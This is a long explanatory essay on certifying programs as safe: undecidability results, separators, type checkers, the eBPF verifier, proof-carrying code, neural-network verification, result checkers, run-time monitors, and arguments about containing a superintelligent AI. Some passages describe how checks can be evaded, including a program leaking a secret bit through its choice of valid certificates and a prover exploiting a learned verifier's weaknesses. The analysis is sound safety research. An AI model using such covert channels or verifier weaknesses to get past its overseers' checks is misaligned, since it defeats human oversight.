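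If a sentence fails in some finite structure, a procedure can confirm this by trying all finite structures in order of size. But no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures. For any machine *e* and input *w*, there is a sentence stating that a structure's objects form a complete record of *e* running on *w* and halting. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when *e* halts on *w*, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when *e* runs forever on *w*.

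The objection is correct that we can decide whether a system is safe on a particular finite computer, but not, in general, whether it is safe on all of them. Suppose a backup program simulates *e* on *w* using whatever memory is available. It deletes the original if the simulation halts and stops if the memory runs out. For any given computer, we can work out what will happen, because the simulation must halt, run out of memory or repeat a configuration. But the program is safe on computers of every size exactly when *e* never halts on *w*, which is undecidable in general.

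The owner, however, has one computer. Given enough time, a single procedure can take that computer's memory size as an input and decide whether the program is safe on it. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a procedure that settles the question for all memory sizes at once, so it does not refute Melo and colleagues' claim about a particular halting system with inputs of a fixed size.

The theorem does matter if a supplier claims to have a general method for certifying programs on computers with any amount of memory. Setting a maximum, such as one terabyte, makes the question decidable again. Even without a maximum, a particular program may have a proof that covers every memory size. For example, the proof that the backup program prints about itself shows that no instruction deletes the file, however much memory the computer has.

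The second part of the objection is that checking even one finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But PSPACE-hardness describes how difficulty grows over an infinite family of questions, and one question about one machine may still be easy. The hardness result also rules out a fast method for the whole family only if P and PSPACE are different. The time theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it too concerns certifiers that must be right about every program.

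If a supplier dismisses Rice's theorem because computers are finite, the owner should ask how the supplier checked the program. A supplier that checked every configuration should be able to state how many there were and how long this took. If the program has more than a few dozen bits of memory, the supplier almost certainly relied on something else, such as a proof or a restriction on what the program can do, and the owner needs to examine that instead.

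## Certifying a program before it runs

The owner of the files needs at least one good backup program, not a verdict on every possible program, and can reject candidates that are hard to judge. Rice's theorem then matters much less, because the owner chooses which programs to consider. The drawback is that some safe programs will fail the check.

### The admission theorem

Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs the owner *must* admit from those the owner *may* admit. The owner may admit any safe program, but the set they must admit can be much smaller. A *separator* is a checkable set that contains every program the owner must admit and no unsafe one. It may include or omit any other safe program.

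A certifier that always answers can admit every program it must admit and no unsafe program if and only if a decidable separator exists. If the certifier is allowed to never answer for some programs, a confirmable separator is enough.

This holds because the programs that a successful certifier admits form a separator, and the certifier decides or confirms membership in it. Conversely, any procedure that decides or confirms membership in a separator can serve as the certifier.

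If the owner must admit every safe program, the only possible separator is the set of safe programs, which is not even confirmable. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, had already covered this case for certifiers that always answer. They also describe the usual solution of enforcing a stricter requirement that is decidable. For example, a certifier can ensure that every admitted program eventually halts by admitting only those that halt within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so the certifier has finitely many inputs to try. However, it wrongly rejects every program that always halts but takes more than 100 steps on some input.

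The theorem does not help find or recognise a separator. Any finite list of safe programs is a decidable separator if those are the only programs the owner must admit. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the list containing only the Goldbach program is a separator, but nobody can know this yet. The owner therefore also needs a reason to believe that the chosen set contains no unsafe program.

Making some requests optional does not always help. Suppose a backup service must accept every safe program from paying customers and may refuse anything from other users. Pérez-Acle shows that no separator exists, because a paying customer could submit any program. Random choices don't help either. Suppose a certifier flips coins, never admits an unsafe program, and has some chance of admitting each program it must. A deterministic procedure can try longer and longer sequences of coin flips and admit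 a program as soon as one of them would make the certifier admit it. This procedure admits every program that the random certifier had a chance of admitting.

### What simple separators give up

The simplest separator for the backup program is the set of programs with no delete instruction, in a language where only that instruction deletes files. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs a test of this kind rejects, using machines small enough to classify exactly. The test accepted no unsafe machines. It accepted 71.9% of safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

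The test rejects a safe machine only if the forbidden operation appears in a state that the machine never reaches. These rejections result from the crudeness of the test, not from undecidability, since a certifier that simulated each machine until it repeated a state would admit all the safe ones.

The confidentiality test admits only machines that publish nothing, and the share of compliant machines it admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. The responsiveness test checks whether the machine's states can form a loop, and it made no errors. The share of compliant machines that a simple separator rejects therefore depends heavily on the requirement.

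### Languages in which every program halts

Some languages allow only programs that halt, for example by requiring each loop to fix its number of repetitions before it starts, or by letting a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input. A checker can test either rule by reading the code. Such a language provides a separator for the requirement that every restore request eventually gets an answer, as long as the program handles each request separately and returns an answer whenever it halts.

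These languages always leave out some halting programs. Suppose every program in the language takes a number and returns a number, and list the programs as *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, .... The function that takes *n*, runs *pₙ* on *n* and adds 1 is computable and always returns a value. But it differs from every *pₙ* on input *n*, so no program in the language computes it. The language therefore cannot express its own interpreter, since adding 1 to the interpreter's result would give this function. A backup program rarely needs such an interpreter, so its programmer may never notice the restriction.

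A guarantee that a program halts does not settle whether it ever deletes the original, as shown by the backup program that takes the number of the night as its input. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the program runs. One loop can double a number 100 times, starting from 1, and a second loop can then repeat an instruction as many times as the resulting number. At a billion repetitions a second, the second loop would take about 40 trillion years.

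### Type systems and abstract interpretation

A *type system* assigns each piece of data a type and rejects programs that use data in ways its type does not allow. The programmer could give the original files a read-only type, with no operation for writing or deleting. If the backup program can reach the originals only through values of this type, it cannot delete them, and the type checker can establish this without running the program. Hamlen and colleagues give the type checkers for Java bytecode and a typed assembly language as examples, along with JFlow, which uses types to control where secret information can go.

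Type checkers reject some harmless programs, such as one that deletes an original only under a condition that never holds. Programmers often get around such restrictions by switching off the checks or calling code in another language, and the guarantee then no longer covers everything the program does. The type system's rules can also be wrong. In 2016, Nada Amin and Ross Tate showed that Java's type rules accept a program that treats a value of any type as a value of any other type. Java's run-time checks still catch the error.

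*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces exact values with descriptions such as ranges. Suppose the originals occupy disk blocks 0 to 999, and the backup program writes to block 1000 + *i*, where *i* is an input between 0 and 499. The analysis adds 1000 to the range of *i*, which shows that the program writes only to blocks 1000 to 1499 and so leaves the originals intact whatever the input.

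Now suppose the program writes to block 1000 + *i* − *i*. This is always block 1000, but an analysis that stores only ranges does not record that both occurrences of *i* have the same value. It subtracts the range 0 to 499 from the range 1000 to 1499, gets 501 to 1499, and rejects the program. A more detailed analysis could record that the two values are equal, but it would take longer and still fail on other programs. Pérez-Acle shows that an analysis can give exact verdicts from its descriptions of programs only if no safe program shares a description with an unsafe one. A procedure that could compute such descriptions and recognise those of safe programs would decide safety.

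This limit matters less when the tool's designers know which programs they have to handle. In 2003 Astrée, an abstract interpreter built for control software, proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software contain no run-time errors such as division by zero. That code avoids features that are hard to analyse, and Astrée's developers refined the tool until it raised no false alarms. The proof does not show that the software flies the aircraft correctly.

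### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs, such as network filters, into its kernel, the core of the operating system. These *eBPF* programs run with access to kernel memory, so an unsafe one could crash the computer or take control of it. Before an eBPF program runs, the kernel's verifier follows the possible paths through the code and records what each register may contain, including the range of any number. It rejects the program if a memory access might fall outside the permitted area, or if it would have to examine more instructions than a set limit.

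Pérez-Acle classifies this as admission through a decidable separator that leaves out some safe programs. Programmers often have to rewrite a harmless program until the verifier accepts it. The classification assumes that the verifier works as intended. In 2020 Manfred Paul showed that it could calculate the wrong range after certain 32-bit comparisons. An attacker could write a program that the verifier accepted but that read and wrote kernel memory outside its permitted area. The set of accepted programs therefore included unsafe ones, so it was not a separator.

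In *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues later checked the verifier's range calculations in 16 versions of Linux. They found new bugs in older versions and proved the calculations sound in the newest version they examined. That proof covers one part of the verifier and would have to be repeated when the code changes. Many Linux distributions also reduce the risk by letting only privileged users load eBPF programs.

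### Proof-carrying code

The eBPF verifier has to establish a program's safety without a supplied proof. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier sends a proof along with the program. The owner of the computer that will run the program publishes a safety policy. When the program arrives, the computer uses the program's code to derive a logical statement that implies the program follows the policy, then checks that the enclosed proof proves this statement.

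The owner's computer derives the statement to be proved from the code it is about to run, so an unsafe backup program can't pass by printing a valid proof about some other program. Altering the program in transit usually changes the statement, so the proof no longer matches. If the proof still matches, the altered program also follows the policy.

Necula and Lee tested this on network packet filters written in assembly language. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and it still is for larger programs and more ambitious policies. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the programs that come with valid proofs form a confirmable separator.

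Even so, the owner has to trust the rules for proofs and the code that derives the statement from the program. An error in either can let through an unsafe program that has a formally valid proof. In 2001, Andrew Appel proposed *foundational proof-carrying code*, a stricter version in which every proof starts from basic logic and a description of the processor's instructions. This leaves less to trust but makes the proofs harder to produce.

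### Full proofs of particular programs: seL4 and CompCert

People can also prove one important program correct by hand, using a proof checker to verify each step, rather than admitting a class of programs. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof shows that everything this code can do is allowed by a much shorter specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods.

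Earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Thomas Sewell and colleagues later removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by checking the compiled code directly.

The hardware assumption proved false for many Intel processors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on these processors read memory reserved for the operating system. The seL4 proofs used a model of the processor without this flaw, so the kernel's developers had to change it for affected machines.

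A verified kernel can protect the originals from unverified programs. A program on seL4 can use a device or an area of memory only if it holds the corresponding permission. The owner could give the backup program permission to read the originals but not to write to them. The guarantee then depends on the kernel and on the disk driver, which runs outside the kernel and needs its own justification.

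CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, addresses a different part of the trusted base, the compiler. Even if the backup program's C code is proved safe, a compiler error could still introduce a deletion. CompCert comes with a Coq proof that the compiled program behaves as the C code allows, unless the code does something that C leaves undefined. The compiler and proof together took about 42,000 lines of Coq and roughly three person-years.

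Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested this guarantee in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by feeding random C programs to several compilers and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's wrong results came from parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed these, about six years of processor time turned up no other program that CompCert compiled wrongly. Errors are most likely to remain in the parts of a program that such a proof leaves out, so anyone relying on the proof needs to know which parts those are.

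### Neural networks and bounded regions of inputs

Suppose the backup program keeps every file that a neural network labels as a photograph. The owner would like a proof that the network recognises all photographs, but nobody can define "photograph" precisely enough to state this. A verifier can instead take one photograph and a small number ε, and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but it does not cover a different photograph.

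Many networks consist mainly of *ReLU* units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are positive, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly settle the question. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and zero outputs. Verifiers avoid trying them all by first calculating a range for each unit, layer by layer, as in abstract interpretation. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier picks a unit that could be either positive or zero and considers the two cases separately. This method, called *branch and bound*, always finishes, at least with exact arithmetic, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

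### Why the problem is hard

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for bounded inputs. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check. It is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether the bounded input region contains an input that violates the property being verified. A list of which units are positive can serve as the certificate, because the rest of the check is linear once those units are known.

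The problem is hard because we can turn any logical formula made of clauses such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃" into a network, and deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-complete. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and each input ranges from 0 to 1.

- For the clause above, one ReLU unit computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.
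- For each variable *x*, two units compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1). This is 0 if *x* is 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between.

The network's first output is the sum over all clauses, and its second is the sum over all variables. Both can be 0 at once exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether this is possible would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks built from formulas in a similar way to test whether verifiers give the right answers.

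Violations are easier to certify than safety because a violation always has a short certificate. If safety always had one too, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would also have one, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all networks. The NP-completeness result supports this if P and NP differ. Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can query a network on only finitely many inputs, and two networks may agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. This second argument applies only to verifiers that cannot look inside the network. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier outputs 1 for every input above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read θ needs no queries. Tools that calculate ranges also read the network's weights, so they can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

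### Transformer encoders

Language models use a type of network called a *transformer*, which can take inputs of different lengths. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence at once. They show that it is undecidable whether any input makes a given encoder, as theorists usually define one, produce a specified kind of output. An encoder finishes its calculation on every input, so this is another undecidable question about programs that always halt.

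The question becomes decidable if the encoder stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. But in some of the cases that Sälzer and colleagues examine, it is still *NEXPTIME-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be checked in exponential time. No algorithm solves such a problem in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

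Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem does not apply directly to language models in use, because they have a maximum input length and limited numerical precision.

### What current tools can verify

The 2026 competition gave 13 tools the same problems, each with a time limit. Its main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 93.8%. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182.

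This solve rate does not carry over to large networks, because small ones supplied many of the problems:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image classification, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
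| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The sentence benchmark also shows that a proof can cover only part of a system. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The verifier examines only the small network, so it can prove that the network labels every list in a certain region correctly, but not that the language model will place every rewording of a sentence in that region.

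Networks that are easier to verify often perform worse. One of the competition's benchmarks uses image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. In a test on 10,000 images, one classifier labelled 83.54% correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.04% as both correctly labelled and unaffected by changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a wider version of the same network, 14.33% of the problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

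The tools sometimes give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved and had no such answers, although its developers had built it in two months using an AI coding tool. A clean record does not prove that a tool is sound, because if a tool wrongly claims that a property holds, the organisers notice only if another tool finds a counterexample.

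Many verifiers also reason as if the network calculated with exact numbers, but the real network rounds at every step. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get a different label on the computer than in the proof. The organisers check counterexamples with one fixed software version, which makes their results repeatable, but they acknowledge that this does not settle such borderline cases. They eventually want each tool to supply a checkable proof whenever it claims that a property holds, so that users would no longer have to trust the tool.

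## Certifying each output or action instead

Even if the owner of the files never gets a proof that the backup program is safe, they can check each output it produces and each command it sends to the disk. For example, if the program reports that tonight's copy of a file is identical to the original, the owner can verify this by comparing the two files, without knowing how the program made the copy or what it will do tomorrow.

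### Checking a result

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A *result checker* tests a program's answer on one input. With high probability, it must accept the answer if the program is right on every input and report an error if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may do either. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be faster than any known way of computing the answer. Otherwise a programmer could use a second copy of the program as its checker, and the copy would repeat the same mistakes.

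Suppose a program outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both. As a certificate, it also outputs the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The checker confirms that 1,008 − 990 is 18, then does two divisions, 252 ÷ 18 = 14 and 198 ÷ 18 = 11. The divisions show that 18 divides both numbers, and no larger number can, because any number that divides 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18.

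The checker needs both parts. The number 9 divides 252 and 198, but every combination of them is a multiple of 18, so no equation of this form gives 9. The number 36 equals 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but it doesn't divide 198. The checker must also get 252 and 198 from the user, because the program could otherwise supply two other numbers and prove a true claim about those.

Some checks use random choices. Suppose a program multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices A and B and outputs C. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that one can check C by choosing a random column *r* of zeros and ones and comparing A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is wrong, the two differ with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss the error is less than one in a million. Each test takes about *n*² steps, while the usual way of multiplying takes about *n*³.

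### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. Suppose there are two diagrams of dots joined by lines, and the prover claims that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the claim is false, the shuffled diagram could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim will pass 20 rounds less than once in a million times, and the verifier never works out whether the diagrams match.

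*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition, which has two conditions. *Completeness* means that if a claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability. *Soundness* means that if a claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does.

Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs of this kind, in which the verifier runs in polynomial time, are exactly those in PSPACE. One of them is whether a program with *m* bits of memory ever deletes the original on a given input, so a fast verifier can confirm the answer even if the program runs for 2ᵐ steps. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computation, and interaction does not help if nobody can do it.

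Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study the case where the verifier is a person questioning a language model. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking one of its *J* requirements at random. If the schedule has a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/*J*.

With 100 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, so checking all 100 is quicker. Random checks save work when an error shows up in many places, as it does in Freivalds's test. More checks also give a person more chances to make a mistake. If the organiser wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met, and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a correct schedule passes 299 checks only about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate how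 many checks can keep both kinds of error within chosen limits, though for some reviewers no number of checks can do this.

### Self-proving models

A language model's average score on a test doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove to a fixed verifier V that each of its answers is correct.

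In the basic definition, every input has one correct answer, and inputs come from a fixed probability distribution. The model receives a random input, gives an answer, and then responds to any questions from V. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that V accepts the answer, and the model is *β-self-proving* if this probability is at least β. Suppose V accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most *s*. Then the probability that the model answers wrongly and V accepts is at most *s*, so a β-self-proving model is right with probability at least β − *s*.

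V's soundness holds for every input and every model, even one with unlimited computing power that has read V's code. The model's verifiability is only an average over inputs, so a 96% self-proving model could fail on every question that a particular user cares about. That user would see rejections, not wrong answers that pass. However, the risk of accepting a wrong answer grows if the user keeps asking until V accepts. If *s* is 1%, a model that always answers wrongly could have up to about a 40% chance of getting an answer past V within 50 attempts.

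Amit and colleagues describe two training methods:

- *Transcript learning* trains the model to reproduce records of exchanges that V accepted. An ordinary program that already solves the problem can supply these.
- *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no such records. The model generates its own answers and proofs, and training makes the ones that V accepts more likely. If V never accepts anything, the model learns nothing, so it needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

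For transcript learning, they prove that the model reaches a high verifiability if the architecture allows it and the agreement between the model and the records is a concave function of the model's parameters. Deep networks do not generally meet the concavity condition. The number of records the theorem assumes grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, which favours proof systems with short proofs. They leave convergence of the reinforcement method to future work.

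The experiment used greatest common divisors, with the certificate described above. V sends no queries and never accepts a wrong answer, so *s* is 0. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested each version on 1,000 held-out pairs.

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
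| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove an answer was much harder than learning to find one. After plain transcript learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs and a wrong answer for 1.2%. V rejects both, so the user cannot tell whether a rejected answer is correct.

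The biggest improvement came from adding the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor by repeated division, to the training records. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the records showed, so they did more than copy those steps. Verifier feedback helped too, but that run took more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with intermediate steps.

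Euclid's algorithm finds both the divisor and the certificate almost instantly, so this task doesn't require a neural network. The experiment shows that a network can learn to prove its answers, but not that one model can do so for many tasks, because these methods train a separate model for each.

Developers now widely use a version of the second method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to train large language models. Training a model with a verifier does not certify its later answers, so the user has to run a verifier on each answer to certify it.

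### Why Rice's and Löb's theorems do not prevent this

Rice's theorem is about judging what arbitrary programs do, so it doesn't limit the divisor checker, which never looks at the program. The checker receives five numbers (252, 198, 18, 4 and −5), does some arithmetic and stops.

The program may even contain a copy of the checker. The program *q* can make a certifier's verdict false by deleting the original, but no program can change the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198.

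Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Relying on the divisor checker requires a different statement, that for all numbers, any answer the checker accepts is right. PA proves this with the short argument about common divisors above, which does not mention provability. A version of the backup program that reasons in PA can therefore prove, without reading its successor's code, that every answer the checker accepts from the successor will be right.

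If the certificate is a formal proof, the user also has to trust the theory the proof uses, but the program does not have to prove that theory sound. The checker is fixed, small and separate from the program, so people can examine it once and the program cannot alter it.

### Machine-checked proofs written by AI

Mathematicians now receive certificates of this kind from AI systems they cannot examine. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model, with Lean proofs for many of them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI has not released the model, but anyone can run Lean on the published proofs.

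Many of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*), and OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts.

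These numbers count only the errors that people found quickly, so they are weak evidence of how many remain. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. Readers of those proofs have to follow each argument themselves or trust a model that they know has made mistakes.

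A Lean proof also certifies only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Zhang and colleagues mention this risk for systems that translate informal proofs into formal ones. A related mismatch arose with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they are right, the problem is solved, but the Lean proof is not evidence for the argument in the paper.

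A valid proof can have other faults that Lean does not check for. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presented ten results, each with a formal proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them.

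Sometimes outsiders can't check a proof because it hasn't been published. In October 2026 OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

### Run-time monitors

Commands can do harm before anyone has read them, so they have to be checked before they run. A *run-time monitor* observes a program as it runs and stops it when it attempts a forbidden action. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which requirements such a monitor can enforce. The monitor's decisions can depend only on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, so it can enforce a requirement only if every run that breaks the requirement does so at an identifiable step.

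Schneider describes monitors as *security automata*, which have a set of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose the backup program must not send anything over the network after reading a private file. The monitor starts in the state "nothing private read" and moves to "private file read" when the program opens such a file. The program can send data in the first state, but the second state has no rule for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries.

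| Requirement | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never deletes the original | Yes, by blocking the command |
| Sends nothing after reading a private file | Yes, by remembering whether it has read one |
| Publishes the same log whatever the secret | No, because this depends on what the program would have done with a different secret |
| Eventually answers every request | No, because the program might still answer later |

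For confidentiality, the owner can enforce a stricter requirement, such as the one in the second row, but this also blocks harmless messages. If a program must answer within 60 seconds, a monitor can detect that it missed the deadline, but stopping the program doesn't produce an answer. Similarly, a monitor can stop the backup program from deleting files, but it can't make the program back them up.

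The monitor blocks the command when *q* tries to delete the original, even if an unsound certifier has approved *q*. It does not need to predict what *q* will do. This works only if every disk command goes through the monitor and *q* cannot alter the monitor. Proof-carrying code avoids the overhead of monitoring each action, but someone has to supply a proof about the whole program.

Stopping a program can also cause harm. Suppose the backup program temporarily renames each original while copying it. If the monitor stops the program during a copy for some other violation, the original still exists under its temporary name, but the owner may not be able to find it.

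### The limits of checking outputs

Many important properties have no efficient check. A checker can compare a copy with its original byte by byte, but it can't determine by arithmetic whether a file is worth keeping. For tasks that are hard to specify formally, such as judging whether code matches an English description, Hammond and Adam-Day train a neural network as the verifier. But the user no longer has a proof that the verifier rejects every wrong answer. It may do well on test cases and still accept a wrong answer from a prover that has learned its weaknesses. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for an earlier training scheme of this type, an optimal outcome of the training game need not give a valid proof system.

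A correct output can also be harmful. Both 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 and 15 × 252 − 19 × 198 equal 18, so the checker accepts either as a certificate. A program that knows a secret bit could use the first when the bit is 0 and the second when it is 1. Every answer would be correct, but anyone who saw the certificates could read the bit. The owner can prevent this leak by accepting only the smallest coefficients, but only if they anticipate it. Similarly, a monitor that blocks only delete commands lets the program overwrite the original with an empty file.

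The checker also becomes part of the trusted base, along with whatever connects the checked output to its use. If the backup program can change a copy after the comparison, the owner may have a correct report about a file that no longer exists. An error in the checker can affect every answer it accepts. The divisor checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic, so a person can inspect all of it. Lean's kernel is much larger and contained the two bugs discovered in July 2026.

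## Applying the checks to claims about AI systems

Several papers use Rice's theorem, or results about computational difficulty, to argue that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe. Other researchers want to build AI systems that come with proofs of safety. A reader can judge either kind of claim by asking the questions that the owner of the backup program asked: which programs and which property the claim covers, what the proof assumes, and what limits of time and memory apply. Many of the mistakes occur when people draw a conclusion about AI from a correct theorem.

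### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a machine far more intelligent than any person. Its program R takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to the result. The *harming problem* is to decide, for any R and D, whether running R on D will harm people. The *containment problem* is to allow the run if it is harmless and prevent it otherwise.

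Alfonseca and colleagues' proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then harms people. Like the backup program that deletes the original after a simulation ends, HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no procedure solves the harming problem. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate every other machine and that its language includes an instruction that harms people.

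*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that engineers reason about particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. This argument is correct but incomplete, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program and only its input varies. CSER therefore adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

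Even that restriction isn't always necessary. The backup program that interprets any script but discards every instruction to delete the original can simulate every machine and is still safe. HaltHarm is hard to judge because it does harm whenever a simulation ends, and a program can run simulations without doing that. We therefore can't extend the theorem's conclusion to a superintelligent machine unless we also know that its harmful actions depend on arbitrary computations in this way.

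The definition of containment is also very demanding because the controller must allow every harmless run. The theorem does not rule out a controller that prevents all harmful runs and some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that complete isolation could contain a superintelligence but would sacrifice its benefits, yet many controllers lie between complete isolation and perfect prediction. They also conclude that, at best, a small rate of error will remain when people decide whether a machine is harmful, but all of those errors could be refusals of harmless runs.

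If harm were a single instruction, as the proof assumes, a run-time monitor could block it without predicting anything. Real harm does not correspond to a single instruction, so somebody has to specify which actions count as harmful, which is a serious difficulty that the theorem does not address.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions are with *busy beavers*, machines that write as many symbols as possible for their number of states before halting. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge completed a proof, checked in Coq, that any five-state machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, and that the unsettled machines all run forever. People could settle this finite list case by case even though no procedure can settle such questions for machines of every size.

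### A language model built for the proof

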